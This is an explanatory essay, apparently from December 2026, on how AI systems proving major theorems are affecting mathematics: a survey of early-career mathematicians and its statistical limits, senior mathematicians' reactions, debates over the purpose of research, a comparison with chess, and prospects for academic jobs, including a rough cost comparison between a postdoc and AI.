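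Some of the pessimism about jobs is about money. Nearly 70% of respondents worried that funds for basic research in mathematics were moving to private AI labs, DeepTech reports. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor. The comparison leaves out the teaching that many postdocs do, but it shows how AI could reduce the number of posts without being as good as a person at the whole job.

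Many respondents also worried about a shortage of entry-level research problems. Huxiu explains that these problems train doctoral students, even if nobody much needs the answers. A student usually starts with a small problem from an adviser, reads what others have done, and proves a technical lemma or part of a larger result. The student learns from failed attempts which approaches are likely to work, and can then take on harder problems with less help. If AI solves the small problems first, the student may have to start with one that is too hard to learn from.

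The same tools can help someone who already has that experience. Huxiu cites Charles Fefferman, a 77-year-old mathematician who thinks AI could make senior researchers bolder. They used to drop ideas with a low chance of success because testing them took too much work, but AI may now be able to test them quickly. A beginner has fewer such ideas and is less able to tell which of the AI's answers are valuable. This could plausibly lead young and senior mathematicians to feel differently about AI, but the survey can't test that because it had no senior respondents.

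### Paying for tools they dislike

Among respondents who described how they used AI in research, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for mathematical errors, 54% to prove specific results, and 13% to produce complete proofs, according to Radar Digital. The two most common uses leave the main argument to the mathematician.

More than 60% pay for a subscription with their own money, DeepTech reports. About 17% of the 268 respondents (46 people) pay $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. That is $2,400 a year from a graduate stipend or a postdoc's salary. If the percentages for paying and for disliking AI are of the same respondents, at least 15% of them both pay for AI and dislike it.

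DeepTech attributes this to a fear of falling behind in a race to publish. A student who works without AI will compete for jobs with others who search, code and prove things faster. It would be rational for each student to buy a subscription even if all of them would prefer that nobody had one. However, some may dislike using AI and still find it good value, as people do when they pay for a gym they don't enjoy. The percentages alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

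Abrishami reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share was 4% in April. Preprints are papers that authors post before a journal accepts them. In August, 6% of them credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures are much lower than the survey's, but they count papers instead of people and depend on what authors choose to disclose. Someone who used a chatbot to find three references might not mention it.

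Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, opened every new preprint in two fields from September 14 to 18 to look for a statement about AI. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), he says he also wanted to contact authors and politely remind them of their responsibility to report their methods properly.

### Secrecy, advisers and departments

The survey's anonymous comments include an account of a research group that explained to an academic visitor a problem its members had been stuck on for months. They all agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, according to DeepTech, the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof.

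The two mathematicians in the previous section made a similar agreement and kept it. Here the agreement failed, and the group had no way to enforce it. The account is anonymous, which makes it hard to check, and the visitor's side is missing. But the story doesn't depend on a company or a secret model. In this account, one person with no grievance against the group was enough to end months of work.

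Another respondent, a pure mathematician, said that major AI announcements this year had made several papers unpublishable while the respondent's collaborators were still writing them.

Some respondents have become more secretive as a result. They avoid discussing current work on social media or at conferences, and are careful about what they say over coffee. Some no longer end their papers with a list of directions for future research. These lists have helped other mathematicians, especially students, find problems to work on, but they can now also be used as AI prompts. If many people leave them out, the shortage of entry-level problems will get worse.

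DeepTech gives no percentage for any of this behavior. The comments establish that some people have changed what they share, but not how many.

Other complaints were about senior colleagues. One doctoral student's adviser often answered questions with "go and ask AI". Several professors had each sent another young researcher AI-generated proofs and asked for help checking them. Some respondents joked that they had gone from collaborators to tools for finding the machine's mistakes. Woodruff told Scientific American about a young colleague who felt completely useless.

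An adviser may be right to send a student to a chatbot with a routine question. But if the adviser would once have worked through the problem at the board, the student misses seeing an expert get stuck and recover, which is a large part of the training. Checking a proof can also be useful practice, but it takes time from the student's own research and may mainly benefit the professor.

More than half of respondents gave their department's response to AI a failing mark. According to DeepTech, most departments still had no clear rules on how much AI a student may use in a paper or how hiring committees should judge AI-assisted work. Students also didn't know whether to spend their time learning the foundations of their subject or using AI to get results faster.

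### Would they stay to digest proofs?

Some senior mathematicians have offered a reassuring picture of the future in which machines find the proofs and people do "proof digestion", turning those proofs into concepts, explanations and teaching that people can use. In the survey, more than half of the early-career mathematicians said they would rather leave the field if research came to consist only of digesting AI's proofs, DeepTech reports.

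Some of their reasons were practical. Respondents asked who would fund large numbers of young researchers for years to explain results machines had already produced. They expected AI to take over the explaining too. A few suspected that the idea appealed mainly to tenured professors and technology companies, who would not have to make a living from it.

The answers are harder to reconcile with the respondents' reasons for choosing mathematics. The top two were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, and solving problems came third. On the face of it, people who care more about understanding than about solving problems should like proof digestion, since its purpose is understanding.

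One explanation is that they want the understanding that comes from working something out themselves. The respondent who compared an AI proof to a bridge over an unexplored valley made this point. Someone can also enjoy explaining mathematics without wanting to spend a career explaining results that somebody else, or a machine, has chosen. A person who thinks the job would soon disappear has a good reason to reject it even if the work sounds pleasant.

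The word "only" also matters. Etingof and Gerovitch, who work in the same department as the people who wrote the survey, want mathematicians to interpret and synthesize what AI produces, but also to explore new mathematics with AI, repair the existing literature, and develop new kinds of exposition. Someone could refuse a career of nothing but digestion and happily accept this broader one. The survey result is strong evidence against telling students that digestion will be enough, but much weaker evidence that they would object to doing some of it.

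### What the percentages can and cannot support

The 69.9% figure is the share of people whose chances of staying had fallen by any amount. Suppose 100 students each have a 60% chance of staying in academic mathematics, so about 60 would be expected to stay. If 70 of them drop to 55%, the expected number falls only to between 56 and 57. If the same 70 drop to 20%, it falls to 32. In both cases, 70% of the students would report a lower chance.

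These starting chances are invented for the example, and many doctoral students leave academia in normal years too. Still, a large majority can become less likely to stay without many leaving. The 8% who had already decided to change course are a better guide to immediate departures, though some of the undecided may also leave.

The survey was also voluntary, so people who were upset about AI may have been more willing to respond. For example, suppose 540 out of 1,000 early-career mathematicians have become less likely to stay. If 20% of those 540 respond but only 10% of the other 460 do, the survey gets 108 replies from the first group and 46 from the second. About 70% of the replies then come from people who have become less likely to stay, although their true share is 54%.

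The true share would be below half only if people whose chances had fallen were more than 2.3 times as likely to respond as everyone else. That could happen if the questionnaire spread among worried friends. The bias could also run the other way, because someone who has already decided to leave mathematics may not bother to answer a survey about its future. If people whose chances had fallen were only half as likely to respond, the true share would be about 82%.

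For a random sample of 268, the usual margin of error would be about five or six percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance error in random sampling, and a self-selected sample can be off by much more.

Things other than AI could also have changed people's expectations. The question about the chance of staying, as Romero quotes it, did not mention AI. A survey of biomedical researchers shows how much other causes could matter. In March 2025, after major changes to American science funding, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur asked 916 doctoral students and postdocs about their career plans. *Before the Exodus?* reports that barely half were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier.

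The mathematicians' survey was about AI, and 81% named AI as a reason they had considered changing plans, so AI was probably the main cause of the fall. But most respondents were in the United States, where young scientists in another field had become much more pessimistic 18 months earlier for a different reason. The 69.9% figure may include people who were also worried about funding.

The biomedical survey is also a useful model. The researchers reached people in 770 labs at 134 institutions, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). They asked people how likely they were to stay now and how likely they had been six months before, which gives the likelihood at each date as well as the direction of change. The survey still relied on memory, as the MIT survey did, and a discouraged student in September may remember July as happier than it was.

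Romero subtitled his article "This is what a dying field looks like", which goes well beyond the data. He qualifies the claim, writing that feelings were changing from week to week and that students might become more optimistic if work that used to be peripheral gained status. He adds that a change in the odds people give themselves may not match what they end up doing. These are good reasons to repeat the survey, ideally with the same people, before deciding that the field is dying. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the survey, because if departments wait until students have left, it will be too late to keep them.

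### Other attempts to ask mathematicians

The survey respondents were much more pessimistic than the people Understanding AI interviewed in July, before most of the events that upset people. Those interviews also included prominent professors along with students, and people who travel to an international congress may be more settled in the profession than average. Both results could be accurate for the people and the month they describe.

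Young people's unease about AI extends well beyond mathematics. Huxiu compares two international surveys by the Pew Research Center. In the 2025 survey of 25 countries, older people were generally more anxious about AI. In the 2026 survey of 37 countries, people aged 18 to 34 were the most worried about its effect on work. Young mathematicians' fears are therefore partly those of their generation, although few other students have seen AI solve their field's most famous problems.

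In October Mark Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, started a questionnaire for researchers at every career stage. Hagen (2026) says in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* that it "definitely won't be" a rigorous survey. Respondents write answers to either six or 14 open questions, and Hagen publishes the answers in full. Some questions are about respondents' jobs and economic positions, so that readers can see how those might affect their views.

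An anonymous commenter replied that statistics from a multiple-choice survey would be more useful, because it was hard to know what people thought "beyond the few who are vocal about their opinions". The commenter wanted to compare answers by career stage, employment, gender, country and homeownership. Five days later the MIT students published their paper, which supplied some of those statistics but included no senior mathematicians for comparison. Hagen understood that another group was planning a broader survey with help from social scientists.

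A poll that began circulating in November uses a different method, described by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account on the social network Mastodon. Participants confirm that they have published in a mathematics journal in the past five years, then receive an anonymous link. They rate statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", see how others have voted, and can add their own statements.

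The publication requirement keeps out people who aren't mathematicians, which is hard to do in an anonymous survey. But it also excludes some of the people the MIT students most wanted to hear from. As theHigherGeometer points out, someone who has finished a doctorate but is still waiting for a journal's decision on a first paper cannot take part.

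## Whether mathematics keeps its purpose when machines prove the theorems

KQED billed its program as a talk with mathematicians about how AI is changing their relationship with math. Steven Strogatz, whose job is secure, had found the change painful. In October he told the journalist Derek Thompson that he had cried while talking to *Wired* a few weeks earlier. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) quotes him as feeling "discombobulated" on some days and "exhilarated" on others, but also feeling "enormous grief."

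To explain the grief, Strogatz brought up a letter that Archimedes wrote to Eratosthenes more than 2,000 years ago. Archimedes expected "no lack of discoverers" to add to his theorems, and Strogatz feels that the letter is addressed to people like him. In Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine*, from October, he struggles with the idea that people's efforts to understand the world may be coming to an end.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist at the University of Geneva, cried too. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said after OpenAI released its 372 results on October 6. He also warned that the release could discourage young scholars, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026).

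In *Care for a little more AI?*, an essay from August, Duminil-Copin (2026) had already explained what he thought was at stake. He describes his history with one problem in percolation, the study of how connections spread through a random network. The problem concerns an endless three-dimensional grid of pipes, each open with probability p and otherwise blocked, independently of the others. The probability that water entering at one junction can travel arbitrarily far is written θ(p). It is 0 for small p and positive above a threshold p_c, which is about 0.249 for this grid. The conjecture is that θ(p_c) = 0, meaning that the probability is still 0 exactly at the threshold. Mathematicians had proved this for a flat grid decades earlier, but not for the three-dimensional one.

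Duminil-Copin tried for years to prove the conjecture and failed, but he considers his relationship with it a success. He calls a mathematical question "a lighthouse in the night". He met Vincent Tassion, his main coauthor in the field, because both were working on the same simplified version of the conjecture. With Michael Aizenman and Vladas Sidoravicius, he proved its counterpart for the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. In doing so, they revived a tool from the 1980s that later helped solve many other problems. His failed attempts also gave him dozens of ideas that he used elsewhere.

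He expected AI to prove the conjecture first, though he had hoped that a young mathematician would show everyone what they had missed. Within days of the essay, news leaked that Claude had proved it. Percolation had been a central part of Häggström's research, and he says in *What a crazy time to be alive* (2026) that none of AI's earlier breakthroughs had shocked him as much.

### Being needed, being first, solving and belonging

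These mathematicians are grieving for different things. Scott Aaronson has lost the sense of being needed, though someone can lose that and still like doing mathematics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026) doubts that he will ever again prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". If he proves one, it will be for enjoyment or edification. Quanta Magazine quotes his view that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems.

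Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, has often encountered beauty in mathematics but most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does, according to Quanta Magazine's profile *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Hours after the profile appeared, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. People can still be first if they choose problems that nobody has given to a machine, but being first then depends partly on finding neglected problems, which is a different achievement from beating everyone who tried.

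People can enjoy solving a problem that someone else has already solved. They do crosswords although the setter has the answers, and a mathematician can work on a solved problem without looking up the proof. But a crossword takes an hour and a research problem can take two years, and it is hard to stay interested for two years when a chatbot could supply the answer at any time.

Strogatz and Duminil-Copin are grieving mainly for a shared culture, which no one can preserve alone. A mathematician who avoids AI can still enjoy working things out, but can't make colleagues work together on a problem that a machine has already solved. Someone in Duminil-Copin's position may miss that collaboration more than proving the theorem.

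### The argument that research loses its point

Early in 2026 a high-school student who wanted to become a mathematician wrote to Martin Hairer, according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). The student feared that AI models would soon "render us useless" and asked what would happen if a machine became much better than people at solving problems. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes a July essay in which Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, described "a profound spiritual crisis". Hampshire worried that finding and sharing proofs could become a quaint craft. In August Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, called language models "an existential threat to the mathematical community", Coda Story reports.

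The fear behind these statements can take the form of an argument with three premises:

1. The point of mathematical research is to prove new theorems.
2. AI will soon do this better than people.
3. If others serve the point of an activity better, the activity loses its point for the people who do it.

It follows that research will soon lose its point for human mathematicians. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

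### Is the point to prove new theorems?

Strogatz and Janna Levin's live discussion in July, six weeks before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, centered on what mathematicians value about doing mathematics. Their guests were Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, American Mathematical Society president Ravi Vakil, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) introduces the episode by asking what happens to the human, creative side of the field once machines can match people at solving problems.

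The history of mathematics gives some reason to doubt that proving theorems is its purpose. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* notes that for long periods mathematicians cared more about calculating and solving problems than about rigor. In the sixteenth century, Italians won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their best formulas secret. Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are famous today less for new discoveries than for organizing existing knowledge. According to the essay, open problems are prestigious now because solving one is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting. If so, theorems are partly a convenient measure of some other achievement.

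Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with William Thurston's line, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work and argues that mathematicians are worried about losing the wrong thing.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two models of progress. In the "checklist" model, mathematics advances as people or machines tick off famous problems. In the "generative encounter" model, mathematics is open-ended, and what counts as progress depends on human purposes and experience. AI can complete a checklist, but the open-ended model doesn't have one. Aougab, who defines mathematics as a human practice, goes further. He compares machines doing all the mathematics to machines doing all the speaking or dancing, which he thinks is impossible as long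 as there are people. He wants to preserve each person's chance to reshape the material in a way that makes sense to them.

These replies rebut the premise as a claim about everyone, but they won't console Tsimerman. He says he works for the hard problem and the race, and nobody knows his motives better than he does. Mathematicians do research for different reasons, so some can lose their main reason while others keep theirs.

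If the purpose of mathematics is understanding, people have a stronger reason to keep learning it than to keep doing research. No machine can understand mathematics for them, so they will always have that aim, but they might pursue it by reading. If AI systems became excellent teachers, someone could understand a great deal of new mathematics without ever doing research, just as most people who understand calculus had no part in inventing it.

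A story from Bessis shows how much understanding has depended on rewards for theorems. Years ago, while preparing a talk in Lausanne, he saw how to prove what he considers his best theorem. He had already left academia and founded a startup, so he announced the theorem in a remark on his last slide and never wrote it up. He hoped a young mathematician would develop it into part of a broader theory, but later realized that claiming the result had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. AI companies at least publish their proofs, but they also take the credit for being first. Unless departments reward explanation much more than they used to, people may have little professional reason to make those proofs understandable.

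András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, accepts that understanding matters but doesn't think it justifies saving problems for people to solve. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he says many recent statements confuse mathematicians' fears for their jobs, which he shares, with the aim of research. He wants to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. He would preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he wouldn't leave problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

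Duminil-Copin's experience is the best evidence against this, because an unsolved problem led him to collaborators, a revived tool and many ideas. A solved problem might not have done the same. People do work hard on existing proofs, and in December hundreds of them filled a lecture theatre to hear about the Riemann proof. But they were following an argument that already existed, while Duminil-Copin made his discoveries by looking for a proof and finding other things. Losing one such problem matters, but the loss would be much greater if AI solved attractive problems faster than people could find new ones.

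### Has AI overtaken people?

AI has a strong record on problems that people have already stated. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounts that someone at a dinner on November 19 asked him whether AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. The next morning he woke to Alpöge's announcement.

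Another result that month surprised him even more. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that reduces this factor to about seven. The best possible growth is n^ω, where ω is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. Many experts were confident that ω was exactly 2. On November 24 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4, so each doubling of n multiplies the work by about 4.76. Half of the proof, a method at least that good, had come out in October. The new half shows that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says he had never expected that proving any limit above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

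In its October release, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 major open problems it had given its model, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, about 6% of all the problems the model tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

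The mathematician Norbert Wiener observed that one careless move can lose a chess game, while one good idea can make a mathematician's reputation despite a wastebasket full of failures. Leykekhman (2026), in *Lessons from Chess*, quotes the remark to contrast the two activities. It also explains why a model with a 9% success rate can transform a field of mathematics, even though a chess program that failed nine times out of ten would be useless.

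The test does favor AI, though, because it uses only open problems, which are by definition ones that people have failed to solve so far. A fairer comparison would also count problems that the AI failed to solve and people solved later. Even so, the total is well beyond what any person could produce.

It is still unclear who will choose the questions. People had posed the famous problems of the autumn, decided that they mattered, and sometimes worked out part of the approach. The percolation proof, for example, relies on a conjecture by the mathematicians Gady Kozma and Shahaf Nitzan. AI can also generate questions, but if the aim is human understanding, people must still decide which answers they want.

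Forming concepts is harder to measure. Bessis says his second-best theorem has a shockingly easy proof, which takes a few pages once the preliminaries are right. When the main contribution is the definitions needed to state a problem, a count of solved problems misses it. Dmitriy Leykekhman thinks people are still better than AI at developing theories, but may not be for much longer.

There are signs that the role left to humans is already shrinking. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the unique games conjecture, found that OpenAI's proof of it introduces a completely new code (a way of representing information) with a strange recursive construction. Aaronson reports that she called it "some alien craziness" and still thinks there may be a proof using a more natural code. An AI system invented an important object, though perhaps not one that will help people think. *Math after AI* warns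 that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed.

As of December 2026, the premise that machines prove the theorems is close to true for theorems people have already stated, but unproven for research as a whole. A mathematician whose sense of purpose depends on AI never learning to form good concepts is taking a big risk, given how many predictions of that kind failed during the year.

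### What chess can and cannot teach mathematicians

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In September, a mathematician compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to that match in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. In *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, Wright (2026) reports Tristan Buckmaster's declaration that "the game is up" and asks whether mathematics has gone the way of chess and Go.

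If mathematics follows the same path as chess, some of the effects may be good. Leykekhman says chess is more popular than ever, though people predicted its death right after Kasparov lost to a computer. Millions play online every day, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has 3.7 million followers on YouTube. Anyone with a chess program can now get an accurate evaluation of a difficult position in seconds. Before, only strong players could explain such positions, and even grandmasters often got them wrong.

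Chess shows that an activity can keep its point even when others do it better. A player wants to find good moves and beat an opponent, and the existence of stronger machines doesn't prevent either. Being outperformed makes an activity pointless only when people value it purely for what it produces. Someone who digs a ditch to drain a field has no reason to continue by hand when an excavator arrives, unless they enjoy digging. Much of what mathematicians say about their work suggests that they enjoy the process of proving theorems.

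But chess is a contest between people, often with an audience, and organizers can exclude computers and still find out which person plays better. Research has no such boundary. The mathematician Weinreich has called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", including jobs reserved for people who avoid AI and extra credit for AI-free papers. *Math after AI* asks whether those papers could cite results that others had obtained with AI. If they could, the separation would soon become meaningless, and if they couldn't, their authors would have to ignore a growing part of what is known. The essay adds that ignoring those results isn't an option for anyone who cares about applications.

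Every chess game also starts from the same position, however many games people have already played. But a theorem has only one first proof, and once a machine finds it, no person can have the experience of being first. And other sciences depend on mathematics, whereas nobody outside chess needs the result of a game. In September, Strogatz and Alex Townsend published an essay in *The New York Times* titled "Mathematics Isn't Just a Game to Let A.I. Solve".

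Mathematical research also depends on people paying for its results, whereas fans and sponsors support chess because they like watching people play. Universities and governments pay for pure mathematics, and Leykekhman expects them to ask very soon what the product is. Mathematicians may therefore lose the salaries that made years of research possible, even if they still find the work worthwhile. Logan Graves, a philosopher of mathematics whom Kasirzadeh quotes, expects the human mathematical community to become something like priests and then monks. Mathematics would then keep its purpose only for people with a vocation and some other means of support.

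Casual chess and streaming have flourished, while the world championship has lost much of its audience. A championship match was under way when Leykekhman wrote in November, but few people outside India, Uzbekistan and the chess world knew the players' names. Mathematics might similarly see more videos, puzzles and amateur enthusiasm but less interest in research.

Chess players also had more time to adapt. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, predicted that computers would play at master level by 1975, which was more than a decade too early. By contrast, almost no mathematicians expected the advances of 2026 even a year before. Leykekhman hopes that technology companies will soon leave mathematics alone, as IBM did with chess when it dismantled Deep Blue after the match. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while general-purpose models will still be able to prove theorems after their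 makers stop advertising that ability.

### Enjoying the work, and wanting the answers

Some mathematicians enjoy their work more now. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité describes finally beginning to use years of notes on ideas that looked interesting for later. Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but forbid it to prove the main theorem. But the models still need a lot of supervision, and Idrissi is extremely concerned about AI's environmental, economic and political effects.

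On the day a machine finished the problem she had worked on for years, Moshkovitz said she could imagine a mathematical world that is "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help check and carry out those ideas. Bischoff's *Can AI make mathematics more human?* reports that Yang-Hui He also thinks the change in mathematical work is good, and The Decoder reports that Trefor Bazett thinks AI and human ingenuity together could bring a golden age. All three describe a partnership in which people still contribute something. If AI began to supply the vision too, they would need another reason for optimism.

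AI has also helped newcomers contribute to mathematics. Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China, used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, a problem about matrices that professionals had failed to solve for decades. AI gave Jin the chance to be first, which Tsimerman feared losing. Strogatz compares mathematics to Wimbledon, where players wear white and value sportsmanship, and the AI companies to the brasher but more democratic U.S. Open.

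Other people mainly want to know what is true. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson mocked the sentence by imagining the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested proofs of all those bizarre identities. The mockery is fair if the sentence is meant as a standard for research, since nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. The sentence is more reasonable as a complaint from people like Duminil-Copin, who saw an open problem as something a whole community was using.

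Aaronson had an open problem of his own, which he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns formulas that take zeros and ones as inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a formula multiplies only a few inputs together at a time, and its value varies by a reasonable amount, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. They had shown that the conjecture, if true, would rule out one kind of enormous quantum speedup, for yes-or-no questions about mostly random data. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

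An AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) jokes that people should listen to him more because his prediction was right. He had cared about the answer for 17 years and was pleased to have it, even though he had not found the proof. In September, he had written that he felt sick at night wondering what future his children could have.

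## Whether mathematics will remain a career

KQED told listeners that its guests would discuss the careers they could expect. Hanna Mularczyk was applying for jobs at the time, and Henry Bosch was still working on his dissertation. Permanent jobs in mathematics were scarce long before AI could prove theorems, so both students would have been unlikely to get one even without AI.

### Permanent posts before AI

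A 2010 Royal Society study of people with British doctorates provides one set of figures for those odds. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) reports the study's findings that 53% left academia straight after the PhD, 17% left after some early-career research, and 30% got a permanent academic post. The study also covered science, technology and engineering, so it doesn't give a separate rate for mathematicians.

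The 30% is also doubtful. In Chiodo's account, 26.5% of the original group later gave up their permanent posts and only 3.5% stayed in academia for their whole careers. That would mean nearly nine in ten people with permanent posts left them, which is hard to believe. Many people read the same Royal Society figures to mean that only 3.5% ever reach a permanent research post.

Chiodo made a rough check for mathematics alone, using an online family tree that records who supervised each mathematician's doctorate. He treated supervising a doctoral student as a sign of having had a permanent job. In an informal sample, about a quarter of mathematicians' doctoral students had gone on to supervise students of their own. But this method misses people with permanent jobs at colleges that don't award doctorates, and the United States has many of those.

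Training more mathematicians doesn't create more permanent jobs. Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Discrete—Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences*, model American careers using degree counts from 1970 to 2020. When vacancies limit hiring, the number of people hired as faculty in a year is:

H = min(aF, C)

Here F is the number of faculty, a is the share who retire or leave each year, and C is the number of candidates ready to take a post. If there are 10,000 faculty and 3% leave each year, 300 jobs open annually, whether there are 600 candidates or 900. In the model, the surplus candidates mostly accumulate in postdocs. The model's hiring rates are assumptions, so it is better for understanding the bottleneck than for forecasting.

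By the same arithmetic, newcomers would be hurt first if universities cut back because of AI. If departments left a third of those 300 vacancies unfilled, the total faculty would shrink by only 1% in the first year, which tenured professors might hardly notice, but the number of jobs for newcomers would fall by 33%. Fewer students might then start doctorates, but that would be little help to someone finishing one now, who has to compete with the postdocs already waiting.

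In early December nobody could say whether such a cut had begun, because departments were still hiring for the following autumn and many doctoral programs were taking applications.

### Who pays mathematicians

Universities pay most academic mathematicians, using money from tuition, governments and donors. Research grants pay for many postdocs. Much of the teaching is for engineering, economics or biology students who need calculus or statistics, and this teaching can justify a department's funding even if few people are interested in its theorems.

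Etingof and Gerovitch point out that endowments for academic mathematics fund a noticeable share of posts, and that universities generally can't use this money for anything else. They also expect teaching jobs to be protected for a while because the educational system changes slowly. Students have had excellent online lectures for years, yet universities still teach in person.

Governments have their own reasons to pay for mathematics. According to Chiodo, Australia made mathematics and statistics a national priority in 2010 and still charges the lowest university fees for them. But governments have that reason only as long as employers want people with mathematical training.

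Research funding looks less secure. Understanding AI describes a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. A government could cut grants for postdocs without affecting calculus teaching.

### The case that the profession will shrink

Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Ken Ono gave a talk to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Ono had left academia for Axiom, a startup that builds AI for mathematics. He told them they "might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist," or into one very different from what they expected. Quanta Magazine reports that the audience was angry and frustrated, and that every slide prompted more questions. One person was not sure what the takeaway was supposed to be.

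That was a fair complaint, since "you need to brace" gives little guidance to someone four years into a doctorate. Ono's employer also benefits if people believe that AI will transform mathematics, but this doesn't make the warning wrong. Jacob Tsimerman had said something similar in July, before he started work at OpenAI: he felt "quite confident" that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do."

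The word "currently" leaves some room for hope. Understanding AI reports that Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who had just won a Fields Medal alongside Tsimerman, predicted at a July press conference that mathematicians will come up with theories and leave some of the technical details to AI. As AI improves, they will change their minds about what counts as a technical detail. Jordan Ellenberg predicted much the same in a 2014 book, writing that if machines took over some kinds of research, mathematicians would reclassify that research as "computation".

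Mathematicians have moved on to harder work before. Nobody lost a professorship because software could do algebra, since there were always problems the software couldn't solve. But this strategy depends on such problems remaining, and Tsimerman doubts that they will. People told him that AI would never do mathematics, then that it would solve contest problems but not do research.

In August, about 40 mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices to discuss what would be left for people if he was right. Daniel Litt, a professor at the University of Toronto, presented the worst case. According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*, he thought it possible but unlikely that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost".

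*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a year-by-year scenario that Litt says is not a prediction. In it, universities keep rewarding papers after AI has made them easy to produce. By 2027 the best way to get ahead is "playing the slot machine for conjectures", in which a mathematician has AI choose a conjecture, prove it and check the proof, then releases the paper without learning much. From 2029 AI also builds theories, and it is unclear who is training the next generation of mathematicians.

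Parts of the first chapter were already true. Three groups had produced very similar proofs of the same conjecture in probability at almost the same time, and two of them said AI had found their proofs. Questions and answers had dwindled on MathOverflow, a website where researchers help one another.

Ono thinks the jobs may vanish because AI does the work. Litt describes a future in which mathematicians keep their jobs for a while but stop understanding mathematics, because their employers reward something else. Universities can change what they reward, even though they can't stop AI from improving. Litt (2026) returned to the subject a month later in *A beginning for mathematics*, where he calls this future "plausibly the default if academic mathematics does not adapt." He argues that if people value human understanding, they will need more mathematicians than ever.

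### A postdoc or $2,000 of AI

One survey respondent imagined an administrator who could spend $40,000 a year on a postdoc or $2,000 on AI.

Neither number is realistic. The most expensive ChatGPT subscription alone costs $2,400 a year, and an employer also pays for a postdoc's benefits, such as health insurance. But many postdocs teach, and somebody else would have to take their classes. The professor would also have to spend time giving the AI its tasks and reading what it produces.

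The table is a rough attempt to include these things. It assumes that benefits add 30% to the salary, that the postdoc teaches three courses which would otherwise cost $8,000 each, and that a professor's time is worth $80 an hour for 45 weeks a year. It also assumes that the professor spends one hour a week with the postdoc or five with the AI.

| | Postdoc | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or subscription | $40,000 | $2,400 |
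| Benefits | $12,000 | none |
| Professor's time | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Saving on teaching | −$24,000 | none |
| Net cost | $31,600 | $20,400 |

The postdoc now costs about one and a half times as much as the AI. These figures are invented, and different assumptions could easily change the answer. Many American postdocs earn well over $40,000, and a salary of $65,000 would double the postdoc's net cost to about $64,000. If formal proof and better writing reduced the professor's work with the AI to one hour a week, the AI would cost only $6,000. The professor's time is the largest part of the AI's cost, so AI could become a much better bargain even if subscriptions never got cheaper.

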